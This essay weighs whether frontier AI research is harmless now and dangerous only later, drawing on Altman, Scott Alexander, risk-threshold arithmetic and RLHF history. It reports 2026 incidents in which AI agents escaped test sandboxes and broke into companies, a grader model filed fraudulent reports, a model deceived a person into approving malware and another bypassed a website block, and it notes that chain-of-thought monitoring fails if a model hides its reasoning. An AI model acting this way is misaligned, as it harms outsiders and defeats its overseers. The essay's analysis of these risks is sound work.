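# Whether frontier AI research is dangerous only in the future, and what follows for research today

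## The claim that AI research is harmless now and dangerous later

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models of its day. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of these companies say they want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human intellectual ability. Some of their leaders have said that such a machine might kill everyone. In January 2023, OpenAI's chief executive described the worst case as "lights-out for all of us" (Tristan Bove, *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both...*, 2023).

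Someone who believes AI could kill everyone might argue for continuing to build it on the grounds that the systems capable of this do not exist yet. On this view, research on present systems does no great harm, and a company can become careful once its work becomes dangerous. Altman gave a version of this argument in February 2023. The blogger Scott Alexander attacked it in March, and a reader defended it in the comments under Alexander's post.

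The risk they were arguing about is existential risk, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. AGI is a looser term. Altman wrote of AI systems "generally smarter than humans". TechRadar's *OpenAI has a new scale for measuring how smart their AI models are becoming* gives an older OpenAI definition, a highly autonomous system that surpasses humans in most economically valuable tasks. A system might well meet one definition but not the other. Daniel Bashir (2023), in *Don't "Plan for AGI" Yet*, suggested that people might drop the term and say what they mean.

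The danger threshold is a more useful notion in a dispute about danger. It is the level of capability at which a system could cause a catastrophe if it is misaligned, misused or stolen, and it may be below AGI on either definition. Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that an AI does not have to exceed all human capabilities to become very dangerous, only enough of them.

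Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, including when nobody can check. Developers train a model by repeating an optimisation step a vast number of times, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and then find out how it behaves. According to Pachocki, the hard part is generalisation. A model learns good conduct in the situations its training covers, but it also has to behave well in situations nobody foresaw. This research takes time, and most of the argument is about how much time remains before the danger threshold.

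### OpenAI's statement of February 2023

Altman published OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* on 24 February 2023, about three months after the release of ChatGPT. He argued that stopping AGI development forever was neither possible nor desirable, and that the transition to AGI should be gradual. OpenAI would release a series of increasingly powerful systems and learn from each one in use, so that humanity would not have only one chance to get things right. This would give institutions time to adapt and write regulation, and let people work out what they wanted "while the stakes are relatively low". The quoted phrase implies that the present is the safe period.

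Altman then said that OpenAI was becoming "increasingly cautious" as its systems came closer to AGI. He promised that it would operate as if the risks were existential, and that it would significantly change its plans if the balance between the benefits and harms of releasing models shifted. He thought it important that efforts like OpenAI's submit to independent audits before releasing new systems. "At some point", he added, it might be important to get independent review before training begins, and for the most advanced projects to agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power used for new models. He also expected that developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical junctures. Nearly all the demanding measures here are left for the future, and few have a date or a measurable trigger.

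Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, had commented on a draft. In *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"* (2023), he answered "hooray" to the line about existential risk but added that he strongly doubted OpenAI would live up to it. He found the sentence about changing plans too vague to understand and asked for more detail. Altman edited that sentence by adding the words "around continuous deployment". If anything, this narrowed the promise, because a company can change how it releases models without changing what it trains.

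OpenAI's conduct at the time also fit awkwardly with the gradualism. Scott Alexander (2023) wrote in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* that a developer who took the idea literally would release one system, wait until society had adapted and alignment researchers had learned everything they could from it, and only then release the next. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late November, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot for its Bing search engine in February, and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. Alexander wrote that nobody thought society had even partly adapted to any of these.

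### The ExxonMobil comparison

Alexander argued mainly through an imaginary press release. In it, ExxonMobil announces that preventing climate change is one of its core values. The company has talked at length with the leading environmentalists, and it firmly commits to doing everything they ask as soon as climate change starts to be a real threat. An environmentalist might be touched by this, but then wonder whether there is a single, easily noticed point at which climate change becomes a threat, whether that point is still ahead, and whether the company will keep pumping oil until then. The environmentalist might also worry that even sincere managers would be inclined to wait for a kind of final proof that never comes.

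The environmentalist's sharpest question is what view of the world could make it consistent for a company to feel no regret about its past business, continue that business unchanged, and also plan to do everything right at some unspecified later date.

Alexander then granted that the comparison is unfair to OpenAI in one respect. Global warming does more harm with each half degree, but AI might do no comparable harm until it reaches some specific point. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, hurt nobody, and Alexander expected that GPT-4 probably wouldn't either. So a company could build chatbots today and plan to start worrying later without contradicting itself, and he found that promise more believable from OpenAI than from an oil company.

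OpenAI's own view of progress makes this disanalogy less clear-cut than it looks. Altman had already called the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence". OpenAI later wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it used to picture AGI as a discontinuous moment and now sees a series of increasingly useful systems. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, disputes the assumption that AI progress will involve no phase changes. Even if capability grows smoothly, harm can still have a threshold, just as a river can rise an inch an hour and flood the town only when it tops the levee. But then someone has to know beforehand where the threshold is, and smooth progress in capability doesn't reveal it.

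The people whom Alexander calls "doomers", who expect advanced AI to end in disaster by default, answer the disanalogy differently. They accept that the chatbots are harmless in themselves but object that building them "burns timeline", meaning that it brings forward the date of dangerous AI and leaves less time to prepare. As an illustration, Alexander noted that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had expected superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, in about 2043, which would have given alignment researchers twenty years. After the recent advances, they expected it in 2031, which left eight.

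Those twelve years do not measure the damage OpenAI did. Alexander suspected the forecasters of overreacting, and a forecast can also move because people learn that the date was always closer than they had thought. But the example shows the kind of harm at issue. In Alexander's adapted version of the oil story, environmentalists are on course to have solar power ready by 2045, but ExxonMobil invents a super-oil that will put every major city under water by 2031. The environmentalists would be furious even if no barrel of it hurt anyone before then.

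### The reply and its premises

One reader, commenting under Alexander's post, called the ExxonMobil analogy bad because ordinary oil business does harm, whereas OpenAI "has burned timeline but hasn't really risked killing everyone". The reader thought it worth noticing that ChatGPT does not do exactly what its designers or users want, but did not consider ChatGPT the threat to watch. The comment also describes a world that Alexander's environmentalist could not imagine, in which business as usual becomes dangerous only in the future. The reader immediately qualified this, saying that research is bad now because it burns timeline and will be bad later because it might kill everyone. The reader still saw a clear reason to expect OpenAI to change once its work becomes truly dangerous, because it will probably recognise the danger.

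This is a more limited defence than it may sound. The reader did not claim that OpenAI's past research was good, or even neutral, only that a company could sensibly behave one way now and another way later. The argument has four premises:

1. The research that the developer does at present carries little direct risk, meaning little chance that the work itself causes harm, through training, testing, internal use, release or theft of the model.
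2. The main cost of that research is lost time.
3. The developer will notice when its work becomes dangerous.
4. The developer will then act differently.

The claim about direct risk can be true of GPT-3 and false of a system trained six years later, so anyone who repeats it has to check it again for current models. OpenAI's own language has changed. In November 2025, *AI progress and recommendations* still treated caution as a future decision, saying that safety studies could help settle whether the whole field should slow down as it gets closer to systems that can improve themselves. Ten months later Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in an essay that "this is a time that calls for extreme caution". The essay does not prove that anyone has crossed a threshold, but it is hard to reconcile with a defence that puts all of the danger in the future.

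Anyone who says the main harm is lost time partly concedes that research does harm now, and how serious that harm is depends on what people would have done with the time. They are also claiming that the other harms are small. Altman listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible harms of releasing models, and one participant in the LessWrong forum's discussion *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* argued that ChatGPT had accelerated such a race, shortening the time available and making it harder for developers to coordinate. If so, some of the damage would remain even if the lost time could be recovered.

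OpenAI's Charter, a public statement of its principles, is a rare example of a developer stating in advance what would make it change course. If another project that shares OpenAI's values and its concern for safety comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI commits to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical condition would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Alexander welcomed the clause but asked who would estimate that chance, and who would decide what AGI is and which projects have the right values. He wanted OpenAI to publish firmer plans, stating what would set off each commitment and what the company would then do, so that nobody could change the conditions later. Without such plans, a developer might notice the danger only in hindsight, when it may be too late to prevent harm.

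The reader argued least for the step from noticing the danger to acting on it. The reader assumes that people who recognize the danger will change course, and perhaps they will, if those in charge believe that their own lives are at stake. OpenAI had an earlier plan like this. In a passage that Simon Willison (2024) reproduced on his blog, Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, reasoned that the company should share its science at first, partly because openness helps with recruitment, and become less open as it got closer to building AI. OpenAI did become less open, but this only weakly supports the premise. OpenAI lost little by the change, since secrecy also protects a company from its competitors, but it would lose a great deal by slowing down near the danger threshold.

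### When burning time could pay

Even if all four premises hold, it doesn't follow that a developer should work at full speed today, because the lost time is still a loss unless something makes up for it. Alexander had not asked OpenAI for its reasoning, but he reconstructed three possible reasons from debates he had heard. A developer might hurry now to gain a lead that it can later devote to safety, to use up the easy improvements so that later progress has to wait for bigger computers, or to bring on an early scare while there is still time to respond. Each would trade a lot of time now for a little more time shortly before the danger threshold.

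Alexander named three conditions for trading time now for time later to be worthwhile. First, using up time now must gain time later. Hurrying to build a lead, for instance, is useless if the developer cannot gain and keep it. Second, a little time later must be worth a lot of time now. The argument for this is that alignment researchers could by then study systems that resemble the dangerous ones, whereas in 2023 they could study how to stop a language model from saying bad words. Third, everyone involved must do their part until then and not fail at the last moment.

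Alexander was sceptical of all three. The reader's comment does not affect the first two, since a developer can recognise danger and change its behaviour without recovering lost time. The condition that everyone play their part includes the premises about noticing and acting, but requires much more. Every company near the front would have to use its lead for safety work when it could use it for products, and governments would have to respond sensibly to a crisis, without ignoring it or making it worse. If any of them fails, he wrote, the time is lost and nobody benefits.

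## When a developer's own work becomes directly dangerous

The defence of OpenAI assumes that a developer's present work carries little direct risk. This was easy to accept in early 2023, when ChatGPT produced text and most of the harm it could do came through the person who read it. Developers have since trained their models to work as agents. These run commands, browse the internet and continue for hours without anyone approving each step, so they can do damage while the company is still building them.

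### Where harm can begin

During training, a developer sets a model a vast number of tasks and reinforces whatever behaviour scores well. If the model has live tools, it acts on real computers as it attempts these tasks. Training can also reinforce unwanted behaviour such as cheating. If the scoring program misses a cheat, the model is rewarded as usual and then cheats more often. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who sees reason to believe that OpenAI's training rewarded successful cheating.

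Testing is risky for a different reason. To learn whether a model could carry out a serious cyberattack, the developer has to give it a similar task and relax the safeguards that would normally make it refuse. Only the sandbox, an isolated computing environment, then keeps the model away from real targets. If the sandbox is misconfigured, the test can turn into a real attack.

Before releasing new models to customers, companies also use them on their own systems. In February 2026 Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before it gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI uses models to grade other models, and Forlini reports that on 6 October one of these graders tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings in an evaluation. Grades help determine which behaviour training reinforces, so a dishonest grader can pass its faults on to later models.

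Releasing a model gives many more people access to it, including some who mean harm. India's cybersecurity agency found attackers using freely available AI tools to break into Indian systems for money. Geo News' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, says govt* (2026) cites the agency as saying that attacks that once took days from entry to final damage now took a few hours.

Theft is a danger even if the developer never releases the model and the model behaves perfectly. A thief who copies the weights, the numbers that training produces, gets the model without the developer's monitoring and access limits. According to Newsbomb's *Anthropic*, a Greek news report on the company's stock-market filing, Anthropic delayed the initial training of a new model by more than a month to better protect against such theft.

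Harm from any of these sources can be local, catastrophic or existential. A break-in at one company is local, because it has identifiable victims who can recover. A catastrophe kills very many people or does damage on the scale of a national economy, but humanity as a whole recovers. Humanity does not recover from existential harm. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could be capable of taking over the internet with a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars (IBTimes UK, *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*). That would be a catastrophe, but would not by itself be existential.

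The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, separates AI hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm, from AI incidents, which have already harmed someone. In December 2025, OpenAI warned that its next models might bring high cybersecurity risks. OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) classed the warning as a hazard because no direct harm had occurred. Within eight months of the warning, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems.

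### Capability, access and safeguards

The harm a malicious user could do with a model depends on its safeguards as well as its capabilities. In September 2026 Anthropic released a single model under two names. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with a different level of safeguards.

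After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, OpenAI built a test that tempted a model to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving its assigned task. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the break-in, tried this in 56% of tests when it ran without production safeguards. Based on later tests, OpenAI also believes that the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI was assessing its own safeguards, but if it is right, its research was exposing outsiders to more danger than its products were, which is the opposite of what people usually worry about when a company launches a model.

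Neither safeguards nor limited access can fully replace the other. A very capable model can do no harm in a sealed computer, and a weak model can circulate freely without threatening anyone's survival. But a very capable model's safety depends on arrangements that can fail quickly. Theft removes most of the safeguards and the developer's control over access at once but leaves the model just as capable, so it can become dangerous without any further research.

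It makes sense to define the danger threshold by capability, because a containment mistake that would cause at worst a local disaster below the threshold could be catastrophic above it. A company that plans to become careful at the threshold needs working containment before it gets there, because a model can cross the threshold during a training run, months before anyone decides whether to release it.

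### The thresholds developers say they have reached

Scott Alexander's imaginary environmentalist doubted that a threat begins at a single, easily noticed point. Developers have tried to create such points by defining them in advance. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, has a level called "High" and a level above it called "Critical". A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

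In February 2026, OpenAI launched the first model that it treated as having High cybersecurity capability. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 1 September, about seven months after the February launch, it said that Astra met the definition of Critical.

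The August announcement gives a good idea of how a company experiences crossing such a line. OpenAI had received the relevant test results over the previous few days and reached its conclusion the night before. It then gathered evidence for more than three weeks before replacing "cannot rule out" with "we now believe". Both dates record when OpenAI's beliefs changed, which had to be after Astra gained whatever ability those early tests measured.

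Developers faced this problem earlier in biology. In 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give the kind of help with weapons that its policy reserved for AI Safety Level 3, a tier with stricter safeguards. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) records that the company released the model under those safeguards. Failing to rule out such help is weaker than showing that the model would give it. A company may apply a threshold as a precaution, and outsiders then learn as much from the label about the limits of the company's tests as about the model.

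Some dangers have no clear threshold. Anthropic also estimates the risk that a model will act harmfully of its own accord. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes its estimate for the model of that name, released in July 2026, as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview". Such an estimate could rise a little with each release without ever reaching an obvious point at which to change course.

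In cybersecurity, "Critical" comes close to being the danger threshold. A system that can break into many hardened critical systems unaided could plausibly cause a catastrophe if it were misaligned or stolen. OpenAI wants safeguards for Astra during development as well as before release, because a misaligned model could do harm even without a malicious user. But finding a flaw is not enough to bring down a power grid, defenders can repair the flaws the model finds, and OpenAI judged the remaining risk low enough for release. The evidence doesn't settle whether Astra is just below or just above the danger threshold, but it does rule out the view that the threshold is both distant and clearly marked.

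### What uncertainty does to "only in the future"

Suppose the danger threshold lies at one of the next ten steps in capability, and each step is equally likely as far as anyone knows. The next step then has a 10% chance of crossing it. If a developer takes that step and learns for certain that it was safe, nine candidates remain, so the chance for the following step rises to 1 in 9, or 11.1%. After k safe steps, the chance that the next one crosses the threshold is 1/(10 − k), which is 20% after five safe steps and 100% after nine.

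These numbers rise because each safe step rules out a place where the threshold could have been, even if nothing about the world gets worse. A developer that has taken five safe steps started with an even chance of crossing the threshold along the way, but its record now looks the same as that of a developer that never ran any risk. So the fact that everyone is alive doesn't establish that past research "hasn't really risked killing everyone". People who say this need an independent reason to think that the threshold was out of reach.

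There was such a reason for GPT-3, since it could do so little. The flat distribution models ignorance, and people in 2020 knew more than it assumes. The threshold may also lie beyond the next ten steps. If the probability of that is 50%, and the other 50% is spread evenly over the ten steps, the next step carries a risk of 5%. After five safe steps, the probability that the threshold lies beyond all ten rises to about 67%, but the risk of the sixth step also rises, from 5% to about 6.7%. A safe record can therefore justify more confidence that the threshold is far off and less confidence that the next model is safe.

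Researchers at Conjecture, an AI company concerned with safety, compare advancing capabilities without having solved alignment to rolling a die that might land on catastrophe. With each advance, the die becomes more heavily weighted against the developers. In this comparison every advance has its own chance of catastrophe, whereas the ten-step example has one fixed threshold that people cannot see. If the first roll carries a 1% risk, the second 2%, and so on up to 10% for the tenth, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten rolls is about 43%.

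A defender of current research can fairly reply that dice are pure luck, whereas developers can test a model before they build a stronger one, and better alignment could make a bad roll less likely. The Conjecture argument allows for this by assuming that nobody has solved alignment. It also depends on the odds of each roll, which the analogy doesn't provide. The argument does show that "only in the future" is a claim about probability, which can be nearly certain for a weak model and much less certain for a strong one. Judging the models of 2026 requires looking at what they did.

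### What models in training and under test did in 2026

The best-known case is the break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents left their sandbox during a cybersecurity test and attacked the company, apparently to get material that would help with the test. According to Hugging Face's reconstruction, reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the agents took about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July and were active inside the company's systems for roughly two and a half days. They ran code on dozens of servers. Hugging Face says the only customer content they accessed was five datasets linked to cybersecurity tests.

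Other developers then found their own cases. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* report most of the outcomes below.

| Developer | Date | Whom the models reached | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | May | Three companies | Gemini broke into all three during a test |
| OpenAI | 18 June | Australia's Medicare statistics portal | The agent entered a portal that held aggregate data; the government found no access to personal information |
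| OpenAI | July | Hugging Face | Agents ran code on dozens of servers and accessed five customer datasets |
| Anthropic | Disclosed July to September | Outside organisations, in four incidents | Models read personal information, downloaded user data, deleted records and uploaded malicious software that real systems installed |
| Meta | Disclosed 5 August | Another company | The model broke in during a test |

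On 18 July Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, whose task was to make up and perform example tasks on random web pages, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The tip ended up as spam. Centrum.cz's *AI od OpenAI získala 147 tisíc řádků neveřejných dat a obešla zabezpečení* reports that in June an OpenAI model took 147,451 rows of non-public data from a research organisation while trying to answer five ordinary questions, all of which it got wrong.

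While the UK AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 that summer, the model invented identities to pressure a real person into approving malicious software. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic found it very difficult to turn the model away from the attack, even after telling it that it was dealing with real developers. In August the institute recorded 19 actions in which models deceived people to achieve their goals, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Hindustan Times.

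The number of such events is unclear. OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 by mid-October. In a lawsuit filed on 16 November, California alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 losses of control, of which it had made 27 public. No court has tested this allegation, and IBTimes UK cautions that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has found. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of incidents. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 in March. These counts use different definitions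 and depend on what people report, so they can't establish an underlying rate.

Industry critics blame many of the incidents on ordinary security lapses, and this explanation fits Anthropic's cases fairly well. A configuration error had left its models connected to the internet although they had been told they were not, and the tests involved fictional targets. Newsbomb reports that Anthropic found no sign of a model hiding its actions or cooperating with others. If a model attacks a real company because it mistakes the company for part of an exercise, better isolation would largely solve the problem.

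OpenAI's cases fit less well. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the Hugging Face break-in was as much a failure of alignment as of security. In June, one of OpenAI's models got around a block on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data. Forlini reports that the model's written reasoning contained repeated doubts about whether this was ethical, but the model went ahead anyway. A better sandbox could have kept it off the website, but wouldn't have changed how it responds to barriers it can get past.

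Newer models may behave better, but evidently we can't assume they will. In the test where GPT-5.6 Sol made an attempt on the forbidden targets more than half the time, Astra never did, and OpenAI calls Astra its most aligned model to date. But OpenAI designed that test around a failure it already knew about, and it later held back Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over unauthorised behaviour.

The incidents refute the premise that a frontier developer's work does no direct harm. Strangers lost data, and companies and governments had to deal with intrusions, because of models that were still in training or under test. The incidents do not refute the reader's narrower claim about killing everyone, since none of the known ones endangered humanity or came near the scale of a catastrophe. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot", which seems about right in the sense that the same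 failure would do more damage in a more capable system with better targets, though the break-in is not evidence that such a system already exists.

### How a developer could cross the threshold without noticing

The incidents also bear on the assumption that a developer will recognise when its work becomes dangerous. OpenAI recognised the danger in the Hugging Face case, but late. The behaviour behind the break-in had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company missed several signs of models escaping their test environments and failed to act on them. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended and three days after Hugging Face had announced it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) notes that OpenAI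 discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

OpenAI has since said that it had seen early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways, but that there was no clear standard for reporting misalignment that doesn't look like a traditional security incident (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). That is a reasonable excuse for patchy disclosure, but without a clear standard, people inside a company can also see the evidence and classify it as something less alarming.

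OpenAI added four June incidents to its list in October, but it had learned of three of them only in August or September. Anthropic found its first three only by going back over more than 141,000 test runs. In India, none of the affected organisations had detected an intrusion itself, so AI companies had to tell them about every one. An automated grader that reviewed the hospital-data model's work did not consistently flag the behaviour. These harms were local, so a delay of two or three months mattered little, but a developer whose model had crossed the danger threshold might not have that long.

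Detecting a problem quickly doesn't guarantee that it will be stopped quickly. California's complaint alleges that an agent escaped its sandbox during a training run on 20 September. OpenAI's systems allegedly detected the escape within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened.

Tests before release also have limits. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Once a model gets everything right, the test can no longer distinguish it from a stronger one. OpenAI also worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws and brought in experts to test Astra against a hardened browser and operating system. This gave OpenAI enough evidence to reach a verdict. But a developer needs harder tests for each new model, and experts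 have to make them faster than the models improve.

In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, an article on OpenAI's alignment blog, Sheahan (2026) accepts that a company can learn only so much from laboratory testing, and that unknown failures inevitably emerge once models are used in the full range of real situations. Sheahan proposes having other models search users' reactions for signs that something went wrong. This is sensible for most failures, but it is of little use against a failure that would kill the first users.

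Mowshowitz, who follows these assessments closely, had already concluded in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic's process was breaking down. He agreed with the company's decision to release Opus 4.6 at its existing safety level, but did not expect the process to give the right answer reliably for Opus 5.

Outside reviewers see even less than the companies do. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, graded a collection of incidents for severity, using mostly public reports. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* warns that METR cannot rule out much more severe cases that companies did not report or did not catch. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, later wrote a 91-page analysis of the Hugging Face break-in. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July,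 although the behaviour had begun in May.

Much of what is known about why the models acted as they did comes from their chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. OpenAI also relies on this text to monitor Astra. It is useful as long as it reflects what drives the model and people can read it. Monitoring would be weakest against a model that wrote down less of its reasoning, or wrote it in a form that people and monitoring programs couldn't follow.

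People can also wrongly suspect AI of causing ordinary technical failures. When systems failed at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation authority in November 2026, the Homeland Security Secretary repeated a contact's suspicion that superintelligence was responsible. IBTimes UK reports that investigators instead found a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity. Officials could presumably also make the opposite mistake and attribute a failure caused by AI to faulty equipment.

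The ten-step calculation assumed that a developer learns for certain whether each step was safe. Suppose instead that, if a model is beyond the threshold, there is only a 20% chance that its danger will become apparent before the next step. If the developer takes one step and nothing happens, the probability that it has already crossed the threshold falls only from 10% to 8.2%. Taking another step then raises that probability to 18.4%. On these assumptions, a quiet period after a new model is weak evidence of safety.

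## How harmless research brings the dangerous date closer

The reader who defended OpenAI conceded that its research had brought dangerous AI closer but did not say by how much, and the defence depends on the amount. If ChatGPT shortened the world's time to prepare by a week, that is easy to forgive, but if it did so by five years, the fact that nobody died along the way is little comfort.

The largest figure in the original exchange was twelve years. As of early 2023, Metaculus forecasters had moved up their date for superintelligence by that much, to 2031. In late July 2026, forecasters there expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. These dates don't continue the old series, because the second question sets harder tests than the first and neither asks about superintelligence. Estimating how much a piece of research brought the date closer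 requires following its effects on other people's work rather than relying on the forecasts.

### What a head start is worth in days

Suppose that AI capability, on some suitable scale, doubles every d months. Getting from the present level C to a dangerous level D then takes d × log2(D/C) months. Now a researcher finds an improvement that multiplies capability by g, once. The starting level becomes gC, and the remaining time falls to d × log2(D/(gC)). The difference between the two times is

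d × log2(g) months.

If capability doubles every four months, an improvement that raises it by 10% brings the dangerous level forward by 4 × log2(1.1) = 0.55 months, or about 17 days. An improvement that doubles capability brings it forward by four months. The same improvement moves the date more when progress is slower. If capability takes a year to double, a 10% gain brings the date forward by about 50 days.

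The time saved doesn't depend on the dangerous level D, so it is the same whether the threshold is one year away or ten. The Conjecture researchers who compared AI progress to rolling a loaded die warned that a slight increase early on an exponential curve could make the first lethal system arrive significantly sooner. Critics in the comments objected that if a discovery takes the field to where it would have been in a year, every later milestone comes exactly one year early. The gap in capability keeps growing, since 10% of a large number is more than 10% of a small one, but the gap in time stays the same. One critic pointed out that the "small increase" in Conjecture's graph amounted to a third to a half of the time left until catastrophe.

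By the same formula, regulators who cut a developer's resources by more than nine tenths may gain much less time than they might expect. In a comment that Holden Karnofsky quotes in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023), Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, assumes that effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grows at least fourfold a year, which means it doubles at least every six months. A developer with a sixteenth of the resources is four doublings behind, so it can build something equally dangerous within two years. Shulman still thought the extra months could be worth having.

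So far d has been fixed, but a discovery can change it. Suppose the 10% improvement is a research tool that nobody else would have built, and that it also makes all later progress 2% faster. If the threshold was three years away, it now arrives about 38 days early instead of 17. If it was only one year away, it arrives about 24 days early. So the distance to the threshold does matter when a discovery speeds up later progress, because a faster pace saves more time the longer it lasts.

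Research brings the dangerous date forward by less if computing power limits progress. If the next milestone needs a data centre that opens in 2028, finding the right algorithm in 2026 may save no time. In less extreme cases, researchers can use the algorithm on the chips they have, but factories and power stations still take years to build. Progress may also slow later, which would make up for part of the time lost.

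Finally, the formula assumes that nobody else would have made the same discovery. If a rival would have made it six months later, capability is back where it would have been after those six months. The dangerous date comes closer only if making the discovery early had a lasting effect, such as leading investors to commit money or someone to start a company. Much of the argument about burned time is about whether there was such an effect.

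### Ideas that spread

A discovery may take years of failed attempts, and a rival who hears about it can skip most of them. In *All of simeon_c's Comments + Replies* on the LessWrong forum, simeon_c argued that catching up is far easier than leading, because a follower only has to guess which path the leader took. simeon_c also guessed that Chinese developers would advance less than half as fast without access to American companies' secrets. Someone replied that Chinese developers were already advancing the frontier, though it was hard to say where they would be without the Llama models that Meta had given away.

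If ideas spread this easily, a company can slow AI a little by keeping its ideas secret. *Stopping dangerous AI ideal lab behavior* lists publishing less research, and persuading others to publish less, as steps a leading company could take. Secrecy seems to have worked for a while with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?*, a discussion of Anthropic's strategy, mentions no large leak about these models from Anthropic before OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek had thoroughly exposed the method. But this also shows that one company's secrecy has limited effect, since other companies can reveal the same idea.

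How much time an idea saves depends on how long others would have taken to find it, and people disagree about this even in hindsight. Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a model to work through a problem step by step. According to the Conjecture researchers, a small circle of people around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, knew the technique for a few years before it became widely known. Developers then trained their models to do it, which made the models much more capable. In the researchers' view, the delay drastically slowed progress.

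A critic answered that the trick became popular when models became smart enough to use it, around the time of Google's large model PaLM. According to the critic, researchers inside the companies had already discussed it many times, and it was the obvious thing to try for getting a model to do mathematics. The critic estimated that the delay had almost no effect. Neither side measured anything, but the critic does describe a case where publishing an idea early changes very little, because present models are too weak to benefit from it and everyone will think of it by the time models are strong enough.

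### RLHF and the money that followed ChatGPT

The fullest argument about how harmless research brings dangerous AI closer concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which began as alignment research. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers to the same question, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and training adjusts the first model towards answers that the second scores highly.

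Paul Christiano, in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), defended his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He thought the simplest plausible way to align a model was to have people judge its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, then train it on those judgements. He expected simple versions of this to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to judge and a model might turn against people too fast for anyone to correct it. He wanted to work on fixing these problems, but most researchers he spoke to thought human judgements were too expensive to train on at all, so somebody first had to show that the basic method worked.

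RLHF worked better than Christiano had expected. A team under Geoffrey Irving built a good deal of infrastructure for training language models and finished the first project with them in 2019. Christiano then took over the team, which improved the method in a follow-up paper until it looked ready for products. Some of his colleagues started applying it to OpenAI's products, and in late 2022 the company released ChatGPT, which relied on it. Critics in the safety community argued that RLHF had hastened the arrival of dangerous AI by making AI more useful and profitable.

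Christiano did not think so. He wrote that RLHF was not very important to revenue yet, since training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. He also expected people who work on safety to contribute only a small part of the field's progress, because they are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up. In a footnote added much later, he offered a "wild guess" that his work on RLHF and early language models probably put him among the top 100 people accelerating AI, but not the top 10. He guessed that he might have sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI forward by "a few days". The two figures agree, as 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

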